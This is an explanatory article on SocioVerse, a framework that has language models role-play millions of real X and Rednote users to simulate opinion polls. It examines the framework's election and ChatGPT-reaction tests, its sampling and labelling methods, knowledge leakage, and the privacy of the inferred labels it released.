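# SocioVerse: simulating public opinion with language models and ten million social media users

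## What SocioVerse is and where its ten million users come from

SocioVerse is a framework for simulating public opinion with language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to reply to prompts. The model receives a description of one real social media user and answers a questionnaire as that person. The framework repeats this for thousands of users, chosen so that together they resemble a target population such as the voters of a US state. The result is something like an opinion poll without interviews. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced the framework in *SocioVerse* and tried it on a US presidential election, the public reaction to the release of ChatGPT, and household spending in China.

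Most of the authors work at Fudan University in Shanghai. Two work at Xiaohongshu Inc., which runs Rednote, the Chinese social network that about nine tenths of SocioVerse's users come from. The first author, Xinnong Zhang, is a doctoral student of Zhongyu Wei, the corresponding author. Fudan University's staff profile *Wei Zhongyu* (2021) lists Wei as director of the Data Intelligence and Social Computing Lab (Fudan DISC). The work continues, and in May 2026 JUFE (2026), a Chinese university of finance and economics, hosted a keynote by Wei on the team's simulation framework.

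### From rules to language models

Social scientists were simulating societies decades before language models existed. In a classical agent-based model, each agent is a small program that follows a written rule. The usual first example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation, in which households from two groups live on a grid and move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even a mild preference for neighbours from the same group leads to sharply divided neighbourhoods.

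The great appeal of such a rule is that anyone can read it, but it covers only one decision. *ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of SocioVerse built for US elections, points out that a modeller can hardly write a person's whole background into a rule, and that nobody can ask a rule-based agent why it voted as it did.

A language model can read a page about a nurse in Ohio, including her posts from last year, and answer almost any question in her role, with reasons. But its answers are hard to explain because nobody wrote down the rule it follows, and they may reflect a stereotype of Ohio nurses more than anything this nurse posted. This makes it very important to compare them with real data.

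Zhang and colleagues call this problem "alignment", meaning the match between a simulation and the society it represents. Most writing about AI uses the word for giving AI systems good values. The researchers see four ways for the match to fail: the model's knowledge may be out of date, the simulated respondents may be the wrong mix of people, the format of a question may differ from how people encounter it in real life, and the model may wrongly predict how a certain kind of person behaves.

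The paper's title also calls SocioVerse a "world model", which is best read as a name for the whole framework. In machine learning, the term usually means a trained model that predicts how an environment will change after an action, and SocioVerse contains no such model.

### The four components

Each component addresses one of the four failures. Suppose a researcher wants to know how American adults would react to a new federal tax on petrol.

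The **social environment** supplies context that the language model lacks. It provides slow-changing background, such as population statistics, local customs and infrastructure (for example, how many people in a county drive to work). It also stores dated and tagged news articles, so that a simulated respondent can follow the course of the tax bill. Finally, it picks posts to suit each respondent's interests and contacts, so a truck driver in Montana and a cyclist in Brooklyn would see different posts about the tax.

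The **user engine** selects who answers. It holds the user pool of about ten million accounts, with their posts and labels such as age, gender and party. In the petrol tax example, it would select accounts whose overall mix of labels matches that of American adults.

The **scenario engine** sets the format, and Zhang and colleagues describe four:

- In a *questionnaire*, many respondents answer the same questions once.
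- In an *in-depth interview*, a simulated interviewer talks to one respondent over several rounds and follows up on the answers.
- A *behaviour experiment* puts respondents under controlled conditions. Half of them might hear that the tax comes with a rebate.
- In *social media interaction*, respondents post, comment and share among themselves over many rounds, which is the format for studying how a rumour about the tax would spread.

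The **behaviour engine** produces the answers from this material. It can use an ordinary language model with a prompt or, for subjects that need expertise, a model with extra training. For people with little influence on the outcome, it can use older rule-based methods, which cost far less to run.

### What the team ran

Much of this design was still a plan in 2025. Zhang and colleagues write that "the current version has only implemented part of our framework", and they list the social environment, interviews and free interaction among the features still to be added. In a 2026 comparison of platforms, though, the team credits the first SocioVerse with a real-world environment. All three published tests used a single round of questionnaires, with no contact between respondents. They ran on general-purpose models working from prompts, including GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

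| Test | Source of users | Simulated respondents | As a share of the accounts from that source | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | X | 331,836 | 33% | 49 |
| Reactions to ChatGPT | Rednote | 20,000 | 0.2% | 18 |
| Household spending in China | Rednote | 16,000 | 0.2% | 17 |

SocioVerse's ten million users are a pool, and each simulation used far fewer. The largest had about 332,000 respondents, one for every thousand people in the United States, and drew on the smaller part of the pool. The two Chinese tests together used fewer than 40,000 of the more than nine million Rednote accounts. A large pool is still useful because a researcher who wants to simulate elderly conservatives in a small state needs enough of them to choose from.

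The format also limits what we can learn from the tests. Schelling's result was interesting because it came from households reacting to one another. Respondents who never interact can produce an average, but not a surprising result of that kind, so the three tests provide evidence about sampling and role-play but not about the claims on how opinions spread.

### Collecting the accounts

The X accounts come from *ElectionSim*, for which the team collected 171,210,066 posts in 50 languages by 9,596,198 users. The posts date from 1 January to 29 December 2020, when the platform was still called Twitter. The team dropped non-English posts, kept users with more than 30 posts, sampled 30 posts from each, and removed accounts with repetitive text. That left 1,006,517 users, roughly one in ten. Posts average 22 words, so each user's sample contains about 670 words.

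These steps shape who is in the pool. Selecting users who post in English only loosely selects Americans, since people in Britain, India and Nigeria post in English too. The 30-post minimum excludes people who post rarely or never. Balancing the sample by age or party does not correct for this if frequent posters think differently from other people of the same age and party. The posts end in December 2020, so they can't show opinions the users formed later.

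On Rednote the pool is much wider and much thinner, with 9,158,404 users and 40,963,735 posts, or about four and a half posts each.

To filter out bots and advertisers, the team measured how much each account repeats itself. *ElectionSim* takes five random posts from each user and averages the word overlap across the ten possible pairs. The overlap is the number of words two posts share, divided by the number of different words in the two together. *SocioVerse* describes a similar measure of word repetition and removes accounts that score above 0.3. As a rough guide, two posts of 20 different words each score 0.33 if they share 10 words. This filter catches accounts that post the same advert all day, but it misses bots that vary their wording and may remove real people who post the same greeting every morning.

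### Guessing who the users are

Users seldom state their race, age or party on their accounts, so the team had to infer them. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 first labelled a subset of accounts on X, with Qwen2.5 replacing Gemini for Rednote. Seven human annotators then labelled accounts again without seeing the models' answers, with at least two people per account. The models' majority vote agreed with the humans in 95.6% of cases on X and 84.9% on Rednote. The team then trained small classifiers on the majority labels of 10,000 accounts per platform and used them to label the whole pool.

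On X, the vote did better than any single model. The best of these, GPT-4o, scored 0.905. On Rednote, the vote hardly helped. Qwen alone scored 0.846, GPT-4o scored 0.723, and Claude scored 0.659.

Agreement with human annotators doesn't establish that the labels are accurate, because the annotators were also guessing from the same posts and nobody asked the users themselves. The two papers also describe the check differently. In *ElectionSim*, five annotators checked the models' existing labels for 200 X users, and people who are shown a proposed answer tend to accept it. If the X figure comes from that check, it is probably too high.

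The classifiers add errors of their own. Their accuracy on test accounts was as follows:

| Attribute | X | Rednote |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.875 | 0.926 |
| Age group | 0.902 | 0.925 |
| Party | 0.849 | – |
| Ideology | 0.810 | – |
| Race | 0.779 | – |
| Consumption level | – | 0.749 |
| Education | – | 0.954 |

For each attribute, the *ElectionSim* team kept the version of the classifier that scored best on the test users, which slightly inflates the results. With only 200 test users, each X figure would also have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

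Such errors make the sample for any lopsided state more evenly split than the state itself, even when the labels match the target perfectly. Suppose, for simplicity, that the pool is half Democrats and half Republicans, and that a classifier mislabels 15 per cent of each group. To represent a state that is 70 per cent Republican, a researcher fills 70 per cent of the sample with accounts labelled Republican and the rest with accounts labelled Democrat. Of the accounts labelled Republican, 85 per cent are Republicans, and so are 15 per cent of those labelled Democrat. The true Republican share of the sample is therefore 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.64.

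Classification errors affect small groups more. Suppose a minority makes up 5 per cent of the pool, and the classifier finds 78 per cent of its members but also assigns 3 per cent of everyone else to it. Then about 42 per cent of the accounts with the minority label belong to other people. The simulated answers may still look right in total, because the label is part of the profile that the language model plays. For the mislabelled accounts, those answers would come from the label, while the attached posts were written by someone outside the minority.

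Zhang and colleagues name 15 attributes: the seven in the table (with income in place of consumption level), and vocation, settlement type, region, employment, marital status, religion, personality and hobbies. They write that each has its own classifier, but their technical appendix reports only five for X and four for Rednote. When a test needed other attributes, the team had language models label only the users it had already sampled, by majority vote. This saves a great deal of money, but it means that the team could not use religion or marital status to choose the X sample. The paper also gives no separate accuracy for these labels, and personality is presumably harder to read from 30 short posts than gender.

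### A comparison with a rival method

Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, compare SocioVerse's two main sampling methods with one of their own. The first SocioVerse method, iterative proportional fitting (IPF), rescales a table of counts until its totals match known population totals. The second, identical distribution sampling, draws users directly from a known joint distribution of attributes.

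Qwen2.5-72B answered a 50-question inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits as each of the selected personas. Hu and colleagues compared the answers with those of about a million real people from 223 countries and regions. Their main score is the average distance between the simulated and human distributions across the traits, so lower is better. Their collection of personas scored 0.2215 before sampling, 0.2063 with IPF, 0.1985 with identical distribution sampling, and 0.1619 with the rival method. The methods ranked in the same order on a second distance measure.

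The test gave the rival method an advantage, because that method selects personas by comparing their Big Five answers with human ones and is then scored on the same questionnaire. SocioVerse's methods balance attributes such as age and party and were never meant to reproduce personality scores. The comparison also covers only the sampling methods and doesn't involve the ten million accounts.

It would be wrong to read this as a defeat for SocioVerse, but one result is awkward for any method that balances a sample by demographics. Matching by SocioVerse's methods closed only 7 to 10 per cent of the gap to the human answers, so a group with the right demographic mix can still answer quite differently from the population. The million humans are an imperfect benchmark too, because they were volunteers who took an English-language test online.

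### Privacy

Zhang and colleagues describe no step at which users gave consent. Beyond reading public posts, the team used them to infer people's party and race, which those people may never have stated, and then released many of these labels. The SocioVerse dataset page offers user IDs with inferred labels for about a million X accounts, along with the samples for the three tests. Zhang dates the release to 14 April 2025. If the classifiers' test accuracy holds across the pool, about 150,000 of these accounts have the wrong party label and about 220,000 the wrong race label, and their owners are unlikely to know.

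As one of several precautions, the team collected only post-related data: the user ID, the text, and counts of likes, comments and (on X) retweets. This excludes private messages and contact lists, but classifiers can still infer users' traits from their posts.

Anyone who wants the released files must share contact details, which leaves a record of who asked, and agree to use the files only for research. The page lists no review of the research plan, and the agreement can't undo it if someone passes a copy on.

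The release also leaves out the text of the posts, in line with X's rules, so researchers must fetch it from X with the user IDs. This somewhat protects people who have since deleted their posts. But each user ID identifies a specific account, so the labels are not anonymous, and they stay in the file even after the posts they were based on are gone.

The successor system, *SocioVerse2*, has the strictest limits on sharing user data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a service that holds 973,928 X profiles and all the Rednote profiles but releases only demographic tags and statistical profiles, never raw posts or identifying details. They concede that a rich enough combination of traits might still identify someone. The service also cannot protect anyone whose ID and labels were in a file that someone downloaded in 2025.

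European Union law treats inferences of this kind as sensitive. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's highest court has read this broadly. In a case about a law that put officials' declarations of interests online, it held that publishing a partner's name falls under Article 9 because the name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, as Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains. Practical Privacy's *Special category edition* notes that the ruling extends to traits that someone can work out by "cross-referencing or deduction". A party label guessed from 30 posts fits that description. The regulation may not apply to a research team in Shanghai, and it has exceptions for scientific research and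 for data that people have plainly made public themselves. But the pool could still include Europeans, because filtering for English-language posts does not exclude them.

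## The US presidential election test

The largest of the three tests simulated a US presidential election. The best models named the right winner in 47 of the 51 contests (50 states and Washington, DC). Zhang and colleagues call this a prediction but never name the year. The election was almost certainly that of 2020, and every model they used came out in 2024 or later.

The evidence for the year comes from the team's earlier paper, *ElectionSim*, which simulated the 2020 election with the same 49 questions. A run with Qwen2.5-72b, simulating one in 1,000 Americans, got 47 places right, including 12 of 15 battleground states. Qwen's score in SocioVerse is the same. Several other battleground figures in the two papers match to three decimal places.

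### How the simulation ran

Each US state has a number of electors who choose the president, and nearly all states give every elector to the candidate with the most votes there. The simulation therefore has to predict the winner of each state correctly, and the national vote matters less.

The team began with population shares for each state. They took these from the Census Bureau's 2022 voting and registration data and the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey that interviewed 8,280 people in the months before the election. The shares for party and ideology have to come from ANES because the Census Bureau doesn't ask about either. The 2022 data are from a midterm election, when voters tend to be older than in a presidential year.

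The sample had one respondent per 1,000 residents, so Wyoming had fewer than 600 and California almost 40,000. Each respondent had a profile of 12 attributes: age, gender, race, income, education, employment, marital status, religion, region, type of area, party and ideology. The prompt contained this profile and some of the user's past posts. In *ElectionSim*, it also included the state, the year (2020) and a description of the two tickets.

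The model then answered 49 questions on 24 topics, from border security to parental leave. The team adapted the questions from the ANES, cutting seven-point scales to three points and telling the model not to refuse. They then added up the votes in each state.

Oddly, the questionnaire printed in both papers has no question about whom the respondent would vote for. Its only item on "voting behavior" records the order of the candidates' names, with the options "Democrat first / Republican second" and the reverse. In the original survey, this item is an administrative note about the interview. The papers may print the wrong item, or the models may have treated the options as a ranking of the candidates and the team may have counted the answers as votes.

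### Iterative proportional fitting

Population data often give the share of Democrats in a state and the share of young people, but not the share of young Democrats. Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) estimates such combinations by taking a table that already has them, such as one from a survey, and rescaling it to match the known shares.

Let $x_{ij}$ be the number in row $i$ and column $j$, $v_i$ the target total for the row and $w_j$ the target total for the column. In round $a$, the method first corrects the rows and then the columns:

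$$x^{(2a-1)}_{ij} = x^{(2a-2)}_{ij}\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_k x^{(2a-2)}_{ik}} \qquad\qquad x^{(2a)}_{ij} = x^{(2a-1)}_{ij}\,\frac{w_j}{\sum_k x^{(2a-1)}_{kj}}$$

Suppose a starting table of 100 people has 60 Democrats and 60 younger people, while the state has 50 of each party, 40 younger people and 60 older ones. Two rounds go like this:

| Step | Younger Democrats | Older Democrats | Younger Republicans | Older Republicans | All Democrats | All younger |
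|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Round 1, rows | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50 | 58.3 |
| Round 1, columns | 22.9 | 24.0 | 17.1 | 36.0 | 46.9 | 40 |
| Round 2, rows | 24.4 | 25.6 | 16.1 | 33.9 | 50 | 40.5 |
| Round 2, columns | 24.1 | 25.8 | 15.9 | 34.2 | 49.9 | 40 |
| Target | | | | | 50 | 40 |

In the first step, for example, the 60 Democrats must become 50, so both of their cells are multiplied by 50/60. This throws off the age totals, which the next step corrects. Each correction disturbs the other totals less than the one before, and after two rounds every total is within 0.1 of its target.

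IPF doesn't change how strongly party is associated with age. The ratio of Democrats to Republicans is twice as high among the young as among the old both before and after the adjustment. Any error in this relationship in the starting table therefore remains in the result.

The team ran IPF in each state on gender, race, age group, ideology and party. It did not converge in most cases, but Zhang and colleagues report that 888 of the 918 marginals (the shares for single categories, 18 per state) ended up within 5% of their targets. Empty cells are a common cause of such failures. If the starting table for a small state has no elderly Black Republicans, multiplication cannot add any. IPF can also fail to converge when targets from two sources contradict each other.

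A gap of up to 5% is harmless for many purposes, but a gap that size in party affiliation matters in a close state. If the 5% is in percentage points, it is larger than the winning margin in eight of the states that decided the 2020 election, including Georgia, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

### Results by model

The team scored each model by the number of states whose winner it predicted correctly and by the root mean square error (RMSE) of its vote shares. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the simulated and actual shares across states. An RMSE of 0.037 means that the simulated share is typically off by about 3.7 percentage points. In a two-party vote, an error of 3.7 points in one candidate's share changes the margin between the candidates by 7.4 points.

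| Model | Correct of 51 | RMSE | Correct of 15 battleground states | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72b | 47 | 0.037 | 12 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47 | 0.046 | 13 | 0.041 |
| Llama3-70b | 43 | 0.064 | 11 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 12 | 0.039 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 10 | 0.065 |
| *Same result as in 2016* | 46 | – | 10 | 0.021 |

The team reports scores for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 only in the battleground states, and left out GPT-4o because of the cost. It blames R1's weak result on "overthinking". *ElectionSim* provides some support for this, as GPT-4o-mini's accuracy there fell slightly, from 75.4 to 73.9 per cent, when it had to give reasons.

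The last row of the table is calculated from official results and does not come from either paper. It scores the forecast that every state votes as it did four years earlier. Only Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin changed sides between 2016 and 2020, so this forecast gets 46 of 51 right. The best simulations get one more state right than this forecast, and Llama3 gets three fewer.

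The battleground states are a fairer test because all five states that changed hands were among them. This calculation assumes the same 15 battleground states that the team lists for its 2024 forecast. Most models called one to three more of these states correctly than the previous election's results would have. But the previous results were closer on vote shares, with an RMSE of 0.021 against 0.031 for the best model. The simulation was therefore useful for spotting which states would change hands, though with so few close states, one or two lucky calls could explain the difference.

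Methods without a language model can also do this well. A regression model based on unemployment, presidential approval and regional party strongholds correctly predicted the winner in 48 of the 51 state-level contests in 2020. *ElectionSim* compares GPT-4o-mini with a classical agent-based model in six states. Both predicted all six winners, with an RMSE of 0.044 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.048 for the agent-based model.

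The errors in those six states deserve a look. *ElectionSim* describes a consistent overestimate of Biden's share, but this holds for only five of them:

| State | Simulated Biden share | Actual share | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 54.1% | 51.4% | +2.7 |
| Ohio | 43.7% | 45.9% | −2.2 |
| Pennsylvania | 52.8% | 50.6% | +2.2 |
| Indiana | 46.5% | 41.8% | +4.7 |
| West Virginia | 38.1% | 30.2% | +7.9 |
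| Missouri | 46.0% | 42.2% | +3.9 |

The team suspects that the model is biased toward Biden. The largest errors are in strongly Republican states, so the simulation may instead be making lopsided states look too even. The comparison includes no strongly Democratic state. One would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a pro-Biden bias would raise Biden's simulated share there, while making the state look too even would lower it.

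### What produces the accuracy

The team removed parts of the system to see how much each one mattered, a procedure known as ablation. These are the scores for the 15 battleground states:

| Version | Llama3-70b | Qwen2.5-72b | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11 (0.045) | 12 (0.031) | 12 (0.039) |
| Without users' posts | 8 (0.051) | 12 (0.033) | 12 (0.052) |
| Without posts or matched demographics | 9 (0.386) | 9 (0.370) | 10 (0.323) |

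*Correct states, with RMSE in brackets.*

Matching the demographics greatly changes the vote shares. Without it, the typical error of 0.37 means that in close states, where the true share is near half, almost nine in ten simulated votes went to one candidate, probably Biden. In *ElectionSim*, Llama3 and Qwen each got 26 of 51 places right with randomly chosen users, the same score as giving Biden all 51. If so, the matching mainly corrected for a pool of users who were overwhelmingly Democratic as the models played them.

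The posts, the distinctive part of SocioVerse, matter much less. Without them, Llama3 predicts three fewer battleground states correctly, and the other two models predict no fewer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that posts reduce the error for all three models, but the evidence for GPT-4o-mini is weak. Its error without posts, 0.052, is identical to the one in *ElectionSim*, where adding posts raised the error to 0.056. The drop to 0.039 in SocioVerse may therefore come from some other change between the two papers.

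Posts look more useful across all 50 states and Washington, D.C. In *ElectionSim*, they raised the number of correctly predicted winners from 38 to 43 for Llama3 and from 43 to 46 for Qwen. Sample size hardly mattered, as increasing it from one respondent per 10,000 people to one per 1,000 helped Qwen predict only one more state correctly.

That leaves party as the most likely source of the accuracy. Suppose a state has 45 per cent Republicans, 25 per cent Democrats and 30 per cent independents, and 95 per cent of each party's supporters vote for their own candidate while the rest vote for the other party's. The Republican then has 44 per cent of the vote before independents are counted, and the Democrat has 26. The Democrat would need four fifths of the independents to tie. Any model that predicts people will vote for their own party will call this state correctly. The model has to predict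 much more than party loyalty only in a state with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, where independents decide the result.

A test on individuals in *ElectionSim* is consistent with this. The team gave models the demographic answers of 1,000 people from the ANES and asked the models to predict the rest of their answers. GPT-4o-mini got 75.4 per cent of all answers right, and 80.3 per cent on six questions closely tied to voting. Accuracy on those six questions fell to 74.7 per cent when the team withheld the person's party, but only to 79.7 per cent when it withheld ideology instead.

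Removing party from the profile lowered the score by only 5.6 points, but the profile still included each person's ideology, race and religion, from which the model could often infer the party. Even a small model, Qwen2-7b, scored 76.4 on the voting questions with the full profile. All models did much worse on a measure that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones, so they predicted a group's typical view better than its less common views. The survey data didn't include respondents' posts, so this test can't show whether posts help to predict a particular person's answers.

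The party shares also came from a survey of the same year. A researcher who knows how many Republicans each state has in autumn 2020 can already predict much of the election result. The ANES also asked people how they intended to vote, so a researcher could count their replies instead of running a simulation. Neither paper reports how well this method predicts the result.

The survey's 8,280 respondents, though, average only 162 for each state and the District of Columbia, which gives a margin of error of almost eight percentage points for a share near 50%. If respondents were distributed in proportion to population, New Hampshire had about 34 and Wyoming about 14. The party targets for small states must therefore be imprecise, even if the sample matches them closely.

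### Knowledge leakage

Knowledge leakage occurs when a model uses information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. The training data for all the models here covered the 2020 election, including who won Georgia and by how much. The team removed posts from November 2020 onward to keep the result out of the prompt, but the models could still draw on what they had learned about it in training.

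*ElectionSim* acknowledges the problem and suggests that GPT-4o-mini may have done better without posts because that version put fewer limits on time and allowed "some degree of knowledge leakage". If so, the two versions differed in their time limits as well as in whether they included posts.

The models were evidently not just repeating a memorized result, because randomly chosen users produced absurd vote shares. It would also be hard for a model to make thousands of separate answers add up to a memorized total.

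Leakage through post-election analysis is subtler and more plausible. After the 2020 election, newspapers and researchers described in detail how different groups voted, including the shift of Latino voters in Florida towards Trump. Training on those articles gives a model information about how a Latino man in Florida probably voted that a forecaster in October 2020 did not have. This information can affect every simulated answer, even if no model recalls the final count.

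Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing older models. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) uses, as far as possible, only models whose training data end before the first vote in its dataset, in January 2024. *ScioMind* (2026) instead makes a smaller claim, calling its simulation of the 2024 US election "an exploratory reconstruction", not a validated prediction. That description would also suit the SocioVerse test.

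### Forecasts made before the 2024 election

The surest protection against leakage is to forecast an election that has not happened yet. The team did this in *ElectionSim*, which simulates Trump against Harris in the same 15 states. It used party shares from 2020 because the 2024 survey was not yet available.

Two other groups also published forecasts with language models. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GA-S3*, used one simulated "group agent" for each state's whole population, fed it news about the campaign and had the groups interact. They date their forecast to 25 July 2024. Yu, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Will Trump Win in 2024?*, submitted on 21 October, had models reason towards a vote in several steps, using both real and synthetic data. The *GA-S3* paper compares all three with the actual winners:

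| Forecast | Correct of 15 | Wrong states |
|---|---|---|
| *ElectionSim* | 12 | Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania |
| *GA-S3* | 12 | Arizona, Georgia, Minnesota |
| Yu and colleagues | 10 | Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania |
| *Same winner as in 2020* | 9 | Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin |

*ElectionSim* got 12 of the 15 states right, as many as Qwen got for 2020 and three more than a prediction that simply repeated the 2020 results. This is the best evidence that the team's method can work without leakage, but it is modest because about half of the 15 states were never in much doubt. Trump won all seven of the states that both campaigns fought over hardest, and *ElectionSim* got four of them right.

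The predicted vote shares were much less accurate. Compared with official results, the forecast had an RMSE of about 0.067, while repeating the 2020 shares would have given about 0.024. The simulation gave Harris 66 per cent of the two-party vote in New Hampshire, where she got 51, and 62 per cent in Nevada, where she got 48. Both are small states with few survey respondents, so inaccurate party targets may have caused these errors.

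Picking the national winner in 2024 was close to a coin toss. *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, which opens a journal issue of such forecasts, counts three Electoral College models that picked Harris and five that picked Trump. *GA-S3* also picked Trump, and its total of 309 electoral votes for him was close to the actual 312 because its errors in four states nearly cancelled out. It wrongly gave Harris Arizona and Georgia, worth 27 votes together, and Trump Minnesota and New Jersey, worth 24.

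## The test on reactions to ChatGPT

The second test simulated how users of Rednote reacted when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Zhang and colleagues had no official count to compare the results with, as they would for an election, and no survey of those users, so they had language models produce the reference answers as well as the simulated ones.

### Respondents and questions

The team picked out the Rednote users in its pool who were interested in technology and treated them as the potential audience for the news. It then ran a keyword search to find those who had posted about ChatGPT, and used them as the reference group.

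The team then drew 20,000 simulated respondents by identical distribution sampling, which matched the audience's combinations of gender, age, education and consumption level. If 8 per cent of the audience are women in their twenties with a degree and a high consumption level, about 1,600 of the respondents should have that combination. The team could count the accounts with each combination because its classifiers had labelled every Rednote account, whereas in the election test it had to estimate the combinations with IPF.

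The paper is unclear about where the respondents came from. Its formula draws them from the whole pool, which would include people of the right age and education who have no interest in technology. But the results section describes them as members of the audience.

Each respondent rated 18 statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), with three each on awareness, risks, benefits, trust, fairness and acceptance. One statement on trust, for example, expresses strong confidence in the accuracy of ChatGPT's output. The design follows a theory of attitudes in which people's knowledge of something shapes their feelings about it, and those feelings guide their behaviour.

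The team limited the context to the time before ChatGPT's release to prevent leakage. As in the election test, this could not remove what the models had learned in training. Some statements, such as "Many people around me use ChatGPT", also make little sense for the moment of release.

### Two measures of the gap

The team used two scores. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. If $p_i$ is the share of the reference group that chose answer $i$, and $q_i$ the share of simulated respondents who did, the usual definition is

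$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. The normalized root mean square error (NRMSE) is the RMSE from the election test divided by a number that reflects the scale. The paper doesn't give the divisor, so the example below uses 4, the distance from 1 to 5. It scores two invented simulations on the average answer to a single question:

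| | Agree (5) | Neutral (3) | Disagree (1) | Average | KL | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | 3.6 | – | – |
| Simulation A | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.4 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Simulation B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 3.6 | 0.248 | 0 |

Simulation B has exactly the right average and a perfect NRMSE, but it is missing most of the people who disagree, an error that shows up in the KL divergence.

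### Results by model

| Model | KL divergence | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72b | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.195 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 0.196 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.263 | 0.072 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.383 | 0.082 |
| Llama3-70b | 0.668 | 0.199 |

Qwen has the best KL divergence and GPT-4o has the best NRMSE, but the paper's text swaps the two models. If the NRMSE divisor is 4, GPT-4o's simulated answers were typically about 0.2 points from its reference answers on the five-point scale, and Llama's were 0.8 points away.

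All the models gave more conservative answers for the simulated respondents than for the reference group. Zhang and colleagues take this as a warning about bias. They also found that GPT-4o-mini's answers for the two groups differed on fairness and acceptance, and suggest that this may be because OpenAI made both the model and ChatGPT. But GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model, has the lowest NRMSE of all the models.

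### No human answered the questionnaire

The main weakness is that the test compared each model's simulated answers with reference answers from the same model. To get these "real" answers, the team had the model play the users who had discussed ChatGPT.

The test cannot detect errors that a model makes equally for both groups. If a model answers 4 to every statement, whichever user it is simulating, the two groups have identical answers and the model gets a perfect score of zero on both measures. The score would be the same even if a survey found that the real users gave trust an average of 2.

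The test can also give an accurate model a lower score. People who post about a new technology are probably more enthusiastic about it than the wider audience, and a model that simulated both groups perfectly would lose points for showing that difference. This could explain some of the "conservative" answers without any bias in the models.

For the same reasons, the table doesn't rank the models by how well they simulate Rednote users. Llama's answers varied more with the group it was simulating, which could be noise or a real difference.

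The test shows how closely a sample matched on a few attributes reproduces a model's portrayal of the people who joined the discussion. The choice of model also matters a great deal, since KL divergence varies almost sixfold between models on the same questions. Neither result measures what Rednote users thought of ChatGPT. The posts the team found by keyword were some evidence of that, and human readers could have rated them for trust or worry. Surveying a few hundred Rednote users with the same 18 statements would have been better.

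### Predicting real replies

Other researchers have tested simulated users against what real users wrote. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, hid each user's last reply to a post or news article and had a model predict it. They used three small models of about 8 billion parameters each, in English, German and Luxembourgish. For each language, they trained the models on 3,800 users and tested them on 650 others.

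The prompt contained up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, a biography that another model had written from those replies, both, or neither. The main score converts the real and predicted replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the distance between them, from 0 to 2. These are the English results for Llama 3.1:

| Information about the user | Without extra training | With extra training |
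|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Giving a model the user's earlier replies worked better than giving it a biography, which supports SocioVerse's decision to give models real posts as well as attributes. But a trained model given no information about the user did slightly better than an untrained one given the user's earlier replies. Most of the improvement from training therefore came from learning what replies on the platform generally look like, and information about the individual user added only about 0.02.

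The distance measure also rewards similar wording. One user replied "LOL" to a post about NASA's hottest month on record. The untrained model predicted a joke about "the land of make believe", and the trained model predicted "LOL the Moon???". Both predictions mock the claim, but the trained model's scored twice as well.

These results may not carry over to SocioVerse, which uses much larger models and questionnaires with fixed answers, but two of them are relevant to Rednote. Predictions kept improving as the number of earlier replies rose towards 29, while the average Rednote user in the pool has fewer than five posts. The success in English also did not extend to every language. In Luxembourgish, training brought the replies closer to the right length but moved their meaning further from what people had written.

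### Simulating three social movements

Wei's group used recorded behaviour before it built SocioVerse. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) simulated Twitter discussions of MeToo, the end of *Roe v. Wade* and Black Lives Matter. These simulated users influenced one another, unlike the respondents in SocioVerse's three tests.

Each simulation had 1,000 users based on real participants. GPT-3.5 played the 300 most influential or active ones, who could post, retweet, reply, like or stay silent. The other 700 each had a single attitude score, which a mathematical rule moved up or down in response to what they saw. The 300 could influence the 700, but not the other way around. The team tried five rules for the attitude scores, set their parameters on one week of each movement and tested them on another, in 14 steps of 12 hours.

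| | MeToo | *Roe v. Wade* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance, accuracy | 0.968 | 0.943 | 0.899 |
| Stance, F1 | 0.340 | 0.336 | 0.374 |
| Post or retweet, accuracy | 0.731 | 0.667 | 0.780 |
| Attitude trend, best rule alone | 0.483 | 0.733 | 0.448 |
| Attitude trend, best rule with GPT-3.5 | 0.724 | 0.758 | 0.605 |

*The last two rows are correlations with the observed trend.*

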